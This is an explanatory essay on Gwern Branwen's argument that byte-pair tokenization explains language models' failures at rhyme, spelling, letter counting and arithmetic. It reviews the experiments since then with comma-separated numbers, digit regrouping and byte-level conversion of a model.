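# "Blame the BPEs": Gwern Branwen on tokenization and the failures of language models

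## What did Gwern argue about GPT-3, and what does byte-pair encoding hide?

"Blame the BPEs" is shorthand for an argument about why large language models, the programs behind chatbots, fail at some tasks that look easy. Before a language model reads text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens and passes the model a number for each one, so the model does not read letter by letter. A token can be a word, part of a word, or a single character or byte. Most developers choose their tokens by a method called byte-pair encoding, or BPE. In 2020 the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that OpenAI's model GPT-3 was weak at rhyme, puns, anagrams and arithmetic largely because BPE hid letters, sounds and digits from it. On this view, critics were wrong to take those failures as proof that the model lacked an ability.

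Gwern Branwen is the pseudonym of an independent writer and researcher. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, a forum essay on the future of GPT-style models, describes him as perhaps the best-known promoter of the idea that ever-larger models are something to worry about. His essay "GPT-3 Creative Fiction" grew out of experiments he began in June 2020 through OpenAI's beta API, a trial service that let outsiders send text to the model and read its output. The essay is mostly poems, parodies and dialogues, with the argument about BPE among them. He first made that argument about GPT-3 alone, but he kept editing the page for years and later added remarks on GPT-4, image generators and DeepMind's model Gopher.

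### How byte-pair encoding works

BPE is a compression scheme. Gwern's reading list, the *‘LM tokenization’ directory*, credits its use on language to a 2015 paper by Sennrich and colleagues about translating rare words. BPE is still the dominant tokenization method in 2026. The procedure starts with text split into single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and adds that symbol to the vocabulary. It repeats these steps until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose.

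If we ignore the spaces in the four-word corpus "low low low lower", the pairs l+o and o+w occur four times each, while w+e and e+r occur once each. If ties go to the pair that comes first, l+o is merged into the new symbol "lo". That symbol is followed by "w" four times, so lo+w is the next merge.

| Merge | New symbol | "low" becomes | "lower" becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | – | l o w | l o w e r |
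| l + o | lo | lo w | lo w e r |
| lo + w | low | low | low e r |

Fourteen letters have become six symbols. Suppose we number the vocabulary so that l is 1, o is 2, w is 3, e is 4, r is 5, "lo" is 6 and "low" is 7. The model then receives "low" as 7 and "lower" as 7, 4, 5. Karpathy and Turgutlu (2025) explain in *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* that each number is used only to look up a row in a table of adjustable values, and the network receives only that row. The number 7 doesn't indicate that the word starts with an l or has three letters. Two more merges would turn "lower" into a single symbol, number 9, and the two words would then have no symbol in common.

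GPT-3's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens: the 256 possible bytes, 50,000 merges, and a marker for the end of a text. Common words get their own token, and longer or rarer ones are split into two or three. A string that resembles nothing in the corpus is split into single characters or bytes, so the tokenizer can encode any text.

GPT-3 used BPE to shorten its input. Its context window held 2,048 tokens, and it could not see anything before that. Gwern estimated that BPE shrinks a text to as little as a third of its length in characters, so about three times as much text fits in the window. Raw bytes would need a vocabulary of only 256, but the sequences would be very long, and the computation needed to relate every position to every other grows steeply with length.

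The splits also depend on spaces and capital letters, which a human reader hardly notices. GPT-2's tokenizer, which GPT-3 inherited, attaches a space to the word after it and treats a capital letter as a different character from its lowercase form. In *bpe blues*, the blogger nostalgebraist used a small script to see how words were split. In the middle of a sentence, "farther" with its preceding space is one token. At the start of a sentence, "Farther" becomes three tokens, " F", "art" and "her". The lowercase word without its preceding space also becomes three, "f", "art" and "her". A model that opens a sentence with "Farther" has to choose its three tokens in turn, and nostalgebraist noted that the sentence could still be about farting until the model chooses "her".

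In a sequel, *bpe blues +*, the same blogger compared "hello", "Hello" and "HELLO" to words from three different languages, but then doubted that this mattered much, since GPT models do well with words. The doubt is reasonable. "Hello" and "hello" appear in the same kinds of sentence, so a model can learn from usage alone that they mean the same. Gwern's argument therefore has to apply to spelling, which is much harder to learn from usage. For example, "cat" and "cot" share two of their three letters but appear in almost none of the same contexts.

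### The argument, and what would count against it

Gwern's informal argument can be divided into four claims, each of which could be wrong.

1. **GPT-3 improved less on character-level tasks than on related ones.** A character-level task is one whose answer depends on the individual letters or digits. Gwern found GPT-3 far ahead of GPT-2 at satire, parody and most kinds of verse, but less improved than he expected at rhyming, alliteration, puns, anagrams, acrostics and sums. He was mostly going by his own reading of samples. If someone scored both models on both sorts of task and found equal gains, there would be nothing left to explain.

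2. **Tokens hide letters.** As a description of the input, this is simply how the software works. Ask for a poem in which every word begins with s, and the letter has one token number while "Sally" may arrive as Sal, l, y, with three others. What is open to dispute is how much spelling a model can work out regardless, from dictionaries, typing errors and spelled-out words in its training text. Gwern later added a finding that the token values inside GPT-2 and a similar model, RoBERTa, suffice to spell only a third of words. He counted that as damage. It is also a good deal more than zero.

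3. **The model must therefore memorize relations between words pair by pair.** To rhyme, in Gwern's account, GPT-3 has to notice that one grab-bag of tokens, the ones that happen to spell a certain sound, goes with another grab-bag, and then repeat the exercise for every other combination. This predicts success with well-worn pairs and failure with unusual ones. A model that did equally well on rare pairs of ordinary words would be working from some general knowledge of spelling or sound, and the claim would fail.

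4. **So exposing the letters should help, while scale alone should help little.** Two kinds of evidence would hurt here. One is a task where the letters are in plain view and the score stays put. The other is a larger model, trained on the same kind of tokens, that suddenly does the task well.

The fourth claim is the one Gwern had the means to test. He gave GPT-3 the same problem in a form that the tokenizer would split differently. Adding commas to long numbers and spaces between the letters of an anagram both improved its performance, but his attempts to do the same for rhyme failed. Such tests are easy to run but not conclusive, because a comma changes both the tokens and the kind of document the prompt resembles. Gwern himself raised the possibility that GPT-3 had learned arithmetic from financial writing, where numbers have commas.

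Gwern made a stronger prediction about rhyme. If BPE had erased the phonetics from the training data, he wrote, no clever prompt would make GPT-3 rhyme fluently, and a larger model would rhyme only slightly better. This was a risky public claim because thousands of people were using the model, and he reports that many of them tried to prove him wrong.

The diagnosis has since become standard teaching. Karpathy and Turgutlu open with a list of complaints about language models, including bad spelling, trouble reversing a string, weakness outside English and poor arithmetic, and attribute every one to tokenization. Gwern summarizes the problem more mildly in *AI Text Tokenization*, writing that tokenization "can cause subtle & surprising errors". Attributing a list of complaints to one cause is not much of an argument. The 2020 essay is useful because it specifies what should change when the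 input changes.

### Four suspects and a maxim

Gwern also concluded from his experiments that when GPT-3 does badly at a task, the cause is usually a context window that is too short, a bad prompt, BPE, or random sampling. He started to consider explanations like "language models will never solve X" only after ruling these out.

The context window is the simplest of the four. The model cannot use a passage that has scrolled out of its 2,048 tokens. Prompts matter more than most people expected in 2020. In OpenAI's paper, GPT-3 scored below chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, but better prompting later raised its score above 70%. In French-to-English translation, GPT-3 did worse with ten worked examples in the prompt than with none, apparently because it treated the examples as a story to continue.

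GPT-3 computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a separate sampling routine picks one, partly by chance. A setting called temperature controls how often the routine picks an unlikely token. A high temperature suits poetry, but in arithmetic it can make the routine pick a wrong digit even when the model gave the correct one the highest probability, and the output doesn't show that this happened.

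Gwern bases the rule on a maxim that he uses as a heading, "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence". If GPT-3 correctly answers a question that it could hardly have guessed or copied, then something in the network can produce that answer. A wrong answer may mean that the model lacks the knowledge, but it may also result from a muddled prompt or an unlucky sample, so Gwern says the question is "whether any prompt works". He compares this with intelligence testing, where a child can easily fail on purpose but can hardly do well by accident, and with surveys, in which about 4% of respondents will agree that lizard-people rule the earth.

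The first half of the maxim needs a qualification. Random answers to a yes-or-no question are right half the time, and a user who draws twenty samples and keeps the best can make a weak model look strong. Gwern was open about selecting his literary samples, keeping roughly one in three to one in five. This is fair for poems, because a good poem exists however many bad ones came before it, but one correct answer in twenty tries at a factual question or a sum is weak evidence of a model's ability.

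Gwern's example of a hasty verdict involves Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two long-standing critics of deep learning. They had no access to GPT-3, and by Gwern's account they looked for failures through AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a modified version of the model. Douglas Summers-Stay, who did have access, then ran their questions on GPT-3 itself. In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis count 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers in 157 tests. Gwern says GPT-3 solved half of what the game version had failed. That supports his warning about testing a model through an intermediary that distorts the results, but GPT-3 still failed 70 tests, nearly all of them on questions that Summers-Stay ran at two different sampling settings.

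### Can the rule excuse any failure?

A critic can fairly complain that a standard like "whether any prompt works" is impossible to meet, because there are endlessly many prompts. Someone who tries fifty and fails has not tried the fifty-first, and if the prompt looks sound, a defender of language models can still blame the tokenizer or the temperature. Gwern weakens his position when he writes that in case after case "the failure was their own", meaning the tester's. Applied without limit, the rule would let a defender discount every failure while counting every success.

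Gwern's explanation is not empty, because each possible cause of a failure can be checked separately, and he sometimes checked one and ruled it out. His best example is the parity task, which is to tell whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, as 1101 does and 101 does not. Someone on the forum LessWrong asked *How well can the GPT architecture solve the parity task*, and Gwern tried it on GPT-3. He put a space between the digits so that each would be its own token. The model mostly copied the previous line. He then looked at the model's probabilities instead of its samples, to remove the randomness of sampling, and found 0 and 1 at about 50:50. Adding more examples to the prompt did not change the probabilities. In the essay he describes this as "no trace whatsoever" of learning from the examples.

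GPT-3 still failed even though the digits were visible, the strings were short and sampling noise had been ruled out. Gwern looked for the cause in how the network computes. GPT-3 produces each token in a single pass through a fixed number of layers, and some problems need more successive steps than one pass allows. He suggested having the model write out the computation step by step, which he called "somewhat cheating". His companion page, "GPT-3 Nonfiction", links to users who did something like this. One of them invented a notation for working through the digits in pairs and reported that GPT-3 almost got it right.

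Theoretical results that don't involve tokenizers give some independent support. Parity is difficult because changing any one digit reverses the answer. Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that in a transformer encoder, a close relative of GPT-3's design, changing one symbol in an input of length n shifts the output only by an amount on the order of 1/n. On long strings, such a network can be right only with confidence barely above one half. Gwern's 50:50 result is consistent with the theorem but doesn't directly confirm it, because his strings were short and GPT-3 was learning from a prompt. Transformers can still compute parity in principle. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałȩga, 2026) reports that earlier hand-built solutions need at least two layers and rely on features that are impractical or do not fit a model that reads from left to right, and it adds a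 new construction.

Gwern makes the other exception in a footnote. In the main text, he lists GPT-3's trouble with "6 word stories", which kept coming out at the wrong length, among the failures he attributes to BPE. The footnote partly retracts this. He writes that trouble counting six letters would come from BPE, but trouble counting six words may not, and that GPT-4 still failed at tasks of the form "do something with n words". That makes sense, since a common word is usually one token and the model can tell where it begins and ends. For GPT-4 he suspected "internal sparsity", a design that saves computation by leaving out some of the network's connections and may lose information needed for counting. He was guessing, because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's design. He considered sparsity a more serious problem than BPE, because BPE is easy to replace.

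He also did not attribute GPT-3's most irritating habit, falling into repetition, to BPE. He called it a mystery, and his best guess was that a model fed its own output drifts further and further from its training data.

These exceptions only partly answer the complaint. They show that Gwern was willing to clear the tokenizer when the evidence didn't support blaming it. The parity case shows how to test for this, by exposing the symbols, reading the probabilities, adding examples, and checking whether the results change. But neither the exceptions nor the rule of thumb specifies how many prompts are enough, so anyone using the rule has to decide when to stop searching.

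### The remedies, and why laboratories kept BPE

Gwern's preferred fix was to give models characters as input. He argued that BPE had made sense for small models with short context windows, but that larger models could do without it. With an effective window of 60,000 tokens, a developer could give up 40,000 of them to switch to character input. Context windows passed that length years ago and models still use tokens, so window size cannot have been the only obstacle.

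Several of his other proposals keep BPE but reduce its effects. One is BPE dropout, published by Provilkov and colleagues in 2019, in which the tokenizer randomly skips some merges during training. The word "lower" in the small corpus above would usually be split into low, e, r, but occasionally into lo, w, e, r or five separate letters. Seeing all these versions in the same contexts encourages the model to learn that they are equivalent, and so what the larger token contains. Another proposal is to encode a small share of the training text as characters throughout; Gwern guessed that 1% or less might be enough. A variant starts training on characters alone and gradually switches to BPE, since he reasoned that a model makes little use of a long window early on anyway. For sound, he suggested converting some of the training text into the International Phonetic Alphabet, so that rhyming words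 would look alike. He offered all of these as ideas and tested none of them on a model of GPT-3's size. His later edits point to byte-level models, which read single bytes, as proof that the drawbacks of going without BPE are modest.

In a forum comment written more than six years after the original choice, Gwern explained why laboratories kept BPE. He called it "merely a quick hack" by someone at OpenAI in around 2017. The model then had a window of about 512 tokens, which was too short to use characters. Whole words were too inflexible for text in many languages, and a convenient library already included BPE. Nobody considered how it would affect poetry. Once the models became important, compatibility with earlier ones became a reason to keep the tokenizer. A commenter on the LessWrong post *A new class of glitch tokens* thought Gwern was right that OpenAI's engineers were rushed and sloppy.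 The commenter added that, when building small models, they had made rare tokens and the handling of digits among the first things they checked.

Gwern thought the other reasons for keeping BPE were financial. Better tokenizers existed, but on the uses that customers pay for they brought small gains compared with further training on human preferences, and better poems would not earn OpenAI much. OpenAI did change the tokenizer when it affected a paying use. For Codex, its programming model, it adopted tokens suited to code so that more of a customer's project would fit into the context window. Otherwise the attitude was to accept the problem and wait for GPT-4, GPT-5 or some other system to drop BPE for unrelated reasons. Gwern thought this was probably correct, though it annoyed him when people ran into a tokenizer problem and announced that deep learning had hit a wall.

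## Is poor arithmetic caused by the way numbers are split?

Researchers have tested Gwern's argument most carefully on arithmetic. It has a strong basis there, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 split numbers into tokens inconsistently. The number 2500 has its own token, while 3500 becomes 35|00 and 4500 becomes 4|500. In the sequel to *bpe blues*, nostalgebraist checked every number from 0 to 9999. Numbers of one or two digits are always single tokens. Of the three-digit numbers, 45% are one token and 55% are two, and the split can fall after either the first or second digit, as in 4|95 and 48|5. Of the four-digit numbers, 2.0% are one token, 95.7% are two and 2.4% are three. The smallest number with three tokens is 4761, which becomes 4|76|1.

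Such splits make addition harder because addition depends on place value. The first token of 35|00 stands for thirty-five hundreds and the first token of 4|500 for four thousands, so a model can't add the two numbers token by token. It first has to work out each token's place value from the number of digits in the tokens after it, which the input doesn't show. Nostalgebraist admitted that a person would also struggle with "this bizarre numeral system".

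### The comma tests of 2020

The simplest remedy was to write the numbers with commas, which break a long number into groups of at most three digits. Matt Brockman (brockmanmatt) tested this in August 2020 and posted the notebook *commas_vs_ints_davinci2B.ipynb* (2020). By Gwern's account, Brockman ran thousands of examples over several orders of magnitude and found that commas made GPT-3 several times more accurate and that dollar signs helped further. Gwern put the improvement at a factor of about three. A user of OpenAI's forum reported that writing numbers out as words also helped.

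Gwern tried the commas on a sum from Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence, in which a questioner asks an unseen respondent to add 34957 to 70764 and gets a wrong answer. GPT-3 also got it wrong without commas. With commas, it restated the sum in dollars and gave the right answer, $105,721. But Gwern had also lowered the temperature and had the API return the most probable of twenty completions, so the correct answer may not be due to the commas alone. The probabilities GPT-3 assigned are better evidence. They were low for every answer it produced without commas, and much higher for the numbers and the answer with commas.

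His other example came from Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti, who had used an equation to illustrate GPT-3's limits. The model solved x + 4 = 10 but answered 50000 to x + 40000 = 100000. When Gwern wrote the numbers with commas, as 40,000 and 100,000, GPT-3 correctly answered 60,000. He reports that it still got the problem wrong without them. Whatever effect the commas had, Floridi and Chiriatti's example showed only that GPT-3 failed when the problem was written one way.

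The dollar signs in the Turing answer fit Gwern's own rival explanation, that GPT-3 learned arithmetic from financial writing. Business documents contain many numbers that are sums or multiples of other numbers on the page, so learning arithmetic helps a model predict such text. If commas help only by making the prompt look like such a document, the improvement doesn't come from how the numbers are split. Brockman's extra gain from dollar signs fits this explanation better than the tokenization one, since a dollar sign should hardly change how the digits are grouped.

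Later work on GPT-3 also showed that a familiar format matters. Akyürek and Akyürek (2022), in *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers*, gave Codex three solved examples followed by 100 pairs of numbers at each length. When they put a comma or a space between the digits, Codex failed at sums it could do in the ordinary format, even though the individual digits were exposed. It recovered much of the loss when the examples showed every step, including the carried digit, but still did worse than with plain numbers. Some prompts also help without changing how the digits are written. *1+1=3. Wait, no, 1+1=2* reports that GPT-3 and the open model GPT-J add more accurately when the prompt has the model double-check its first answer.

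### Lining up the groups

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 allowed a better test because OpenAI had made their tokenizer split numbers consistently. It has a token for every string of one, two or three digits and cuts longer numbers into groups of three from the left, so all seven-digit numbers split in the same way. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) had the models add pairs of numbers with seven to nine digits, each of which takes up three tokens. They used 90 problems, ten for each combination of lengths, and set the temperature to zero to remove sampling noise. With eight solved examples in the prompt and the numbers written without commas, the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 got 75.6% of the sums right and GPT-4 got 84.4%. With commas, the scores were 97.8% and 98.9%.

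Their example shows what the commas change:

| | Plain | With commas |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 208 0 | 8 302 080 |
| Second number | 352 945 6 | 3 529 456 |
| Answer | 118 315 36 | 11 831 536 |

With commas, the model can add each group separately: 080 and 456 make 536, 302 and 529 make 831, and 8 and 3 make 11. Without commas, the first groups are 830 and 352, which make 1182, and a carry from the next group raises that to 1183. The answer's first token can hold only 118, so the 3 moves to the start of the second token and every later digit shifts by one place.

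Singh and Strouse then ran 1,300 problems on GPT-3.5 with the length of the answer controlled. Without commas, the model got 844 of 900 sums right when the answer was as long as one of the two numbers, but only 33 of 400 (8.25%) when the answer was longer than both. In nearly all its failures on the longer answers, it got the first three digits right but missed the fourth, which is the first digit of the second token. With commas, it got 1,275 of the 1,300 right. The number of carries in a problem made no clear difference. Many of the 900 easier sums paired numbers of different lengths, whose digit groups also don't line up with each other, so GPT-3.5 could handle some misalignment.

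The financial-text explanation seems unlikely, because the scores hardly changed when Singh and Strouse replaced the commas with spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs, and numbers written like 8#302#080 are rare in financial documents. They also checked whether the extra tokens simply gave the model more steps in which to compute. Separators placed from the left, as in 830,208,0, add just as many tokens, but they did not help and often lowered the scores. Extra spaces around the plus and equals signs didn't help either.

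Familiarity might still explain the difference, since 8#302#080 groups digits the way people do and 830,208,0 does not, but it doesn't explain the error pattern as well. A familiar format should help with sums of every kind, whereas errors with the plain format occurred mainly when the answer had one more digit than the numbers being added.

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) regrouped digits without using separators. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, normally receives numbers split into groups of three digits from the left. The researchers instead grouped the digits from the right, without retraining the model. Its score on 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. Since there were no commas or dollar signs to suggest financial text, the regrouping itself must account for the gain.

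None of these tests used GPT-3, whose number tokens were much messier. The nearest substitute is Anthropic's Claude 2.1, which still used ordinary BPE for numbers. Google engineer Max Buckley (2024) gave several models 300 sums each, again using seven- to nine-digit numbers and eight solved examples.

| Model | Digit grouping | Plain | With commas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | ordinary BPE | 28.3% | 100% |
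| GPT-3.5 Turbo | threes from the left | 50.3% | 97% |
| Llama 3 70B | threes from the left | 68% | 98% |
| GPT-4 | threes from the left | 90.6% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | threes from the left | 94% | 98.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | threes from the right | 99% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | threes from the right | 100% | not tested |

Claude 2.1 improved by a factor of three and a half, much as Gwern reported for GPT-3. On numbers of 18 to 20 digits, its score rose from 0.3% to 72.7%. Anyone who tested it only on plain numbers would have concluded that it could not add. Anthropic doesn't publish its tokenizer, so Buckley worked out the grouping in Claude 3 by asking the model to copy "1000" and cutting off its output early. The output began with "1", not "100". This change can't account for all of the Claude 3 models' high scores, since Anthropic also trained them differently.

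These experiments support Gwern on addition, with two reservations. First, GPT-3.5 could still recover the digits from its tokens. When Singh and Strouse had it copy each plain problem with commas before solving it, it did nearly as well as when the prompt already had commas. But it regrouped the digits only when the prompt made it rewrite the numbers. Second, larger models depended less on the commas. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on plain numbers, and its June 2023 version further narrowed the gap between plain numbers and numbers with commas. The gap widened again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse presume is a smaller model. Gwern's argument implied that scale alone would do little for such tasks, which looks too pessimistic for addition.

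### Multiplication and carrying

If the grouping of digits were the only problem, a tokenizer with one token per digit would solve it. Many developers have adopted this approach, and *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) lists Llama 2, Mistral, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 among the model families that use it. Single-digit tokens do seem to help. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which they consistently gave better arithmetic.

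Single-digit tokens do not make a model good at all arithmetic. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) compares two ways of feeding numbers to a model, using a score that rises towards 1 as the answers get closer to the true values. In one training setup, the single-digit model scored 0.965 on addition, 0.797 on multiplication and 0.550 on division. A model that received each whole number as one specially constructed token scored 0.965, 0.985 and 0.983, but it did much worse at calculating means, scoring 0.381 against the single-digit model's 0.779. The form of the input clearly still mattered, but hidden digits do not explain the single-digit model's poor division, since it received every digit separately.

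Addition is difficult partly because a model writes the leftmost digit first, while carries come from the right. The sum of 44,444 and 55,555 is 99,999, but the sum of 44,445 and 55,555 is 100,000, so changing the last digit of one number can change every digit of the answer. A model has to account for the carry before it writes anything, however its tokenizer splits the numbers. Singh and Strouse point to earlier findings that models learn addition more easily when they write the answer backwards, which makes the algorithm simpler.

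Multiplication adds a second difficulty. A digit in a sum depends on two digits and a carry, but in the product of two four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right depends on four products of digits, plus the carries from the three columns before it. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) traces the failure to training. It examines a model that learned to multiply through implicit chain-of-thought, a method in which the developer trains the model on written-out steps and gradually removes them. Inside that model, the researchers found the connections between distant digits that multiplication requires, so the network can represent the solution. Ordinary training, which only rewards predicting the next token, does not lead a model to form these connections.

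*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, a reply from March 2026, attributes the difficulty to the layout of the input rather than to the tokenizer. It argues that digits are far apart only because we write the problem on one line. If we lay it out as a grid, with the digits of one number along the top and those of the other down the side, each step needs only neighbouring cells. A network built for this layout needs just 321 adjustable values. The result is similar to Gwern's argument, since a change of format makes a hard problem easy. But the network's designers also built it around the steps of long multiplication, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary language model would multiply well if given a grid.

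Tokenization also affects how much a model must compute at once. A model with a token for 578 has to finish the sum 347 + 231 in one pass, whereas a single-digit model can produce the 5 first and the other digits in later passes. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) concludes that the two models are learning fundamentally different tasks. Single digits may therefore help partly by giving the model more steps, a separate benefit from making the digits visible.

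Developers still disagree on how to group digits. Qwen models give each digit its own token, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have tokens for every number of up to three digits. The survey *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) calls number tokenization "a persistent bottleneck", but the evidence it cites dates from 2023 and 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores suggest that tokenization had already stopped being a bottleneck for addition of ordinary length by then.

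Longer calculations remained difficult even for models with a thinking mode, which can write down partial products and carries before answering. Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, found that o1, an early OpenAI model of this kind, struggled to multiply numbers of more than nine digits. Leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, still failed to add sufficiently long numbers. Language models have since proved major open theorems, so their errors in long calculations were a poor measure of their mathematical ability.

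## Do models fail at spelling, anagrams and letter counting because they cannot see letters?

Gwern tried the same remedy on letters as on numbers, putting a space between the letters of anagrams. Each letter then has its own token, which is the same in the scrambled word as in the solution. If "listen" and "silent" are single tokens, they have no tokens in common, but " l i s t e n" and " s i l e n t" are the same six tokens in a different order. GPT-3 seemed to improve considerably, even though the spaced text took about three times as many tokens. Acrostics, poems in which the first letters of the lines spell a word, didn't work when Gwern entered them normally but did when he exposed the relevant letters.

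His third example was a letter analogy, a type of problem that Douglas Hofstadter devised in the early 1980s and Melanie Mitchell revisited in *Can GPT-3 Make Analogies?* For example, if abc changes to abd, what does pqr change to? Gwern gives his version as "abc : abcd :: ijk : ijl", where "abcd" is probably a slip for "abd", since only abd leads to ijl. GPT-3 failed this problem without spaces between the letters but solved it with spaces.

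These trials were informal, and Gwern reports no sample sizes, so we can't tell how large the improvements were or how often they would recur. He also says that GPT-3 failed to solve some letter analogies even with spaces. *Response* (2023) replies to a paper that credited GPT-3 with a general ability to solve analogies without examples. It reports that the model failed even the easiest variants of that paper's letter problems.

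Zheng and colleagues, who had improved Llama's addition by regrouping digits, ran a better version of the test. They had the tokenizer split the prompt into single characters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, without adding spaces to the text. On 1,001 questions about how often a letter occurs in a string that is normally a single token, the score rose from 66.5% to 73.5%. They also gave the model 3,594 random five-letter strings, such as "isman", and asked for words beginning with those letters, which is close to writing an acrostic. That score rose from 49.7% to 57.4%.

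Both results favour Gwern, but the gains are modest. Llama still miscounted more than a quarter of the time when it could see every letter. The same treatment added 14.3 points on a task about what a piece of code does, which has much less to do with spelling. It also lowered the scores of all three models tested on CUTE, a benchmark of small exercises with letters and words, by 5.7 to 15.3 points. Zheng and colleagues found evidence that models treat text split this way as misspelled. The unfamiliar split may therefore offset some of the benefit of seeing the letters. If so, such tests understate how much the letters would help a model trained on them.

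### How a model learns letters it never sees

A model that reads tokens can learn spelling from dictionaries and other text that spells words out, because a word's usual token appears there near the tokens for its individual letters.

The tokenizer's inconsistency also helps models learn spelling. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, show that GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into str, aw and berry, while the same word in capitals after an apostrophe becomes 'S, TR, AW, B and ERRY. Once a model has learned from usage that these are the same word, the different splits give it clues about what the longer pieces contain. Uzan and Pinter (2026), in *CharBench*, attribute this explanation to Kaushal and Mahowald (2022). BPE dropout deliberately introduces similar variation. But a model also has to learn the spelling of each token, and Rabe and colleagues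 count 22 different tokens across their variants of "strawberry" and 11 for forms of "apple".

In 2021, Itzhak and Levy found that the embeddings in GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the values that represent each token, contain enough information to spell only about a third of words. Gwern counted this as damage from tokenization. The finding covers only the embeddings, and the rest of a network may contain more spelling information. It is also out of date. In a November 2026 test, Qwen3.8-27B, which reads ordinary BPE tokens, correctly spelled all 400 words it was given.

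### Counting letters and finding them

A model that can spell "strawberry" may still miscount its r's. Counting them became the best-known example of the problem because even the largest models kept answering that there were two. Gwern's page has an earlier example, in which *Wired* asked GPT-3 and GPT-4 for ten six-letter words with k as the third letter and was shocked when they failed. Gwern attributed the failure to BPE.

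Uzan and Pinter tested that explanation statistically. They drew 175,000 strings of four to ten characters from a public text collection, with equal numbers of each length. They asked seven models four kinds of question about the strings: how often a given letter occurs, how many different letters there are, where a given letter first appears, and where it last appears. The models, which included GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B, all use BPE. They were told to answer with only a number, so they couldn't write out the letters first. On average they got 50.3% right.

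| Question | Average, seven models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| How often does this letter occur? | 77.3% | 89.5% |
| How many different letters are there? | 48.0% | 65.5% |
| Where does this letter first occur? | 43.6% | 64.7% |
| Where does it last occur? | 32.4% | 63.1% |

The "strawberry" question is thus the easiest of the four, and the *Wired* request, which depends on a letter's position, resembles the harder ones.

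The researchers then calculated how closely each model's errors followed properties of the word. On the counting question, the average correlation between a correct answer and the number of tokens in the word was only −0.05, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. The correlation was −0.21 with word length and −0.31 with the number of times the letter appeared, so words with more of the letter were harder. On the question about a letter's position, GPT-4o's accuracy fell as the token containing the letter got longer. Token length mattered more there than any other property they measured, with correlations of about −0.25. In weaker models, the letter's actual position often mattered more.

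The position results are what we would expect if Gwern is right, since a longer token hides more letters. The counting results are weaker evidence against him than they seem, because every word in CharBench reached the models as tokens. Splitting a word into three tokens hides its letters almost as well as keeping it in one, so comparing the two can't show how well the models would count if they could see the letters. The link between accuracy and the true count could also come partly from guessing. The models tended to undercount, and a model that favors small numbers will do best when the letter occurs once.

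Ciphers provide stronger evidence of another cause. Gwern listed ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one thirteen places later in the alphabet, among the tasks that BPE spoils. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ciphers of this type in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). It decoded 51% of messages when the original text was a probable sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an improbable one. It also did better with a shift of thirteen, which is common on the internet, than with a shift of two, which is rare. The tokenizer splits up the coded text in either case, so the model's inability to see letters can't alone explain these differences. A follow-up found that OpenAI's o1 scored much higher but still did better on probable text.

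These findings don't rule out tokenization as a partial cause. GPT-4 may have relied on probable text partly because it had poor information about the letters. Someone reading a bad photocopy also does better with ordinary sentences than with odd ones, because they can guess the illegible letters from what they expect the sentence to say.

### The same model with and without tokens

The most direct test is to remove a model's tokens. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) did this in *One Byte, One Token* with Qwen3.8-27B, the model that spelled 400 words correctly. They cut its vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384, leaving the 256 possible bytes and some special symbols, and kept the rest of the network. They then trained it further, for about a week on eight high-end graphics processors, until it could read and write in bytes. They call this conversion byteification.

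They compared the two versions on CUTE. Its 14 tasks include spelling a word, identifying which words are spelled alike, and finding, deleting, inserting, substituting or swapping letters. Most of the letter tasks have a counterpart that uses whole words in a sentence, which shows whether the model can follow the instruction. Without thinking mode, the byte version averaged 84.0% and the token version 75.2%.

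| Task | Letters: tokens | Letters: bytes | Words: tokens | Words: bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | 83.8% | 94.0% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Delete | 67.5% | 82.8% | 96.8% | 96.2% |
| Substitute | 37.2% | 71.2% | 96.5% | 95.5% |
| Insert | 21.2% | 44.2% | 98.0% | 98.2% |
| Swap | 11.0% | 22.5% | 76.8% | 92.8% |

The token version inserted words almost perfectly, so it could follow the instructions, but it managed only about a fifth of the letter insertions. It could also spell, but it mostly couldn't use the spellings in other tasks without first writing the letters out. The byte version, which receives each letter separately, did better on every letter task, as Gwern would expect. It still failed more than half of the letter insertions and over three quarters of the letter swaps.

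The control is imperfect because the byte version was trained on extra material, including dictionaries of Chinese characters and words, that the token version didn't get. The researchers also converted the model only once.

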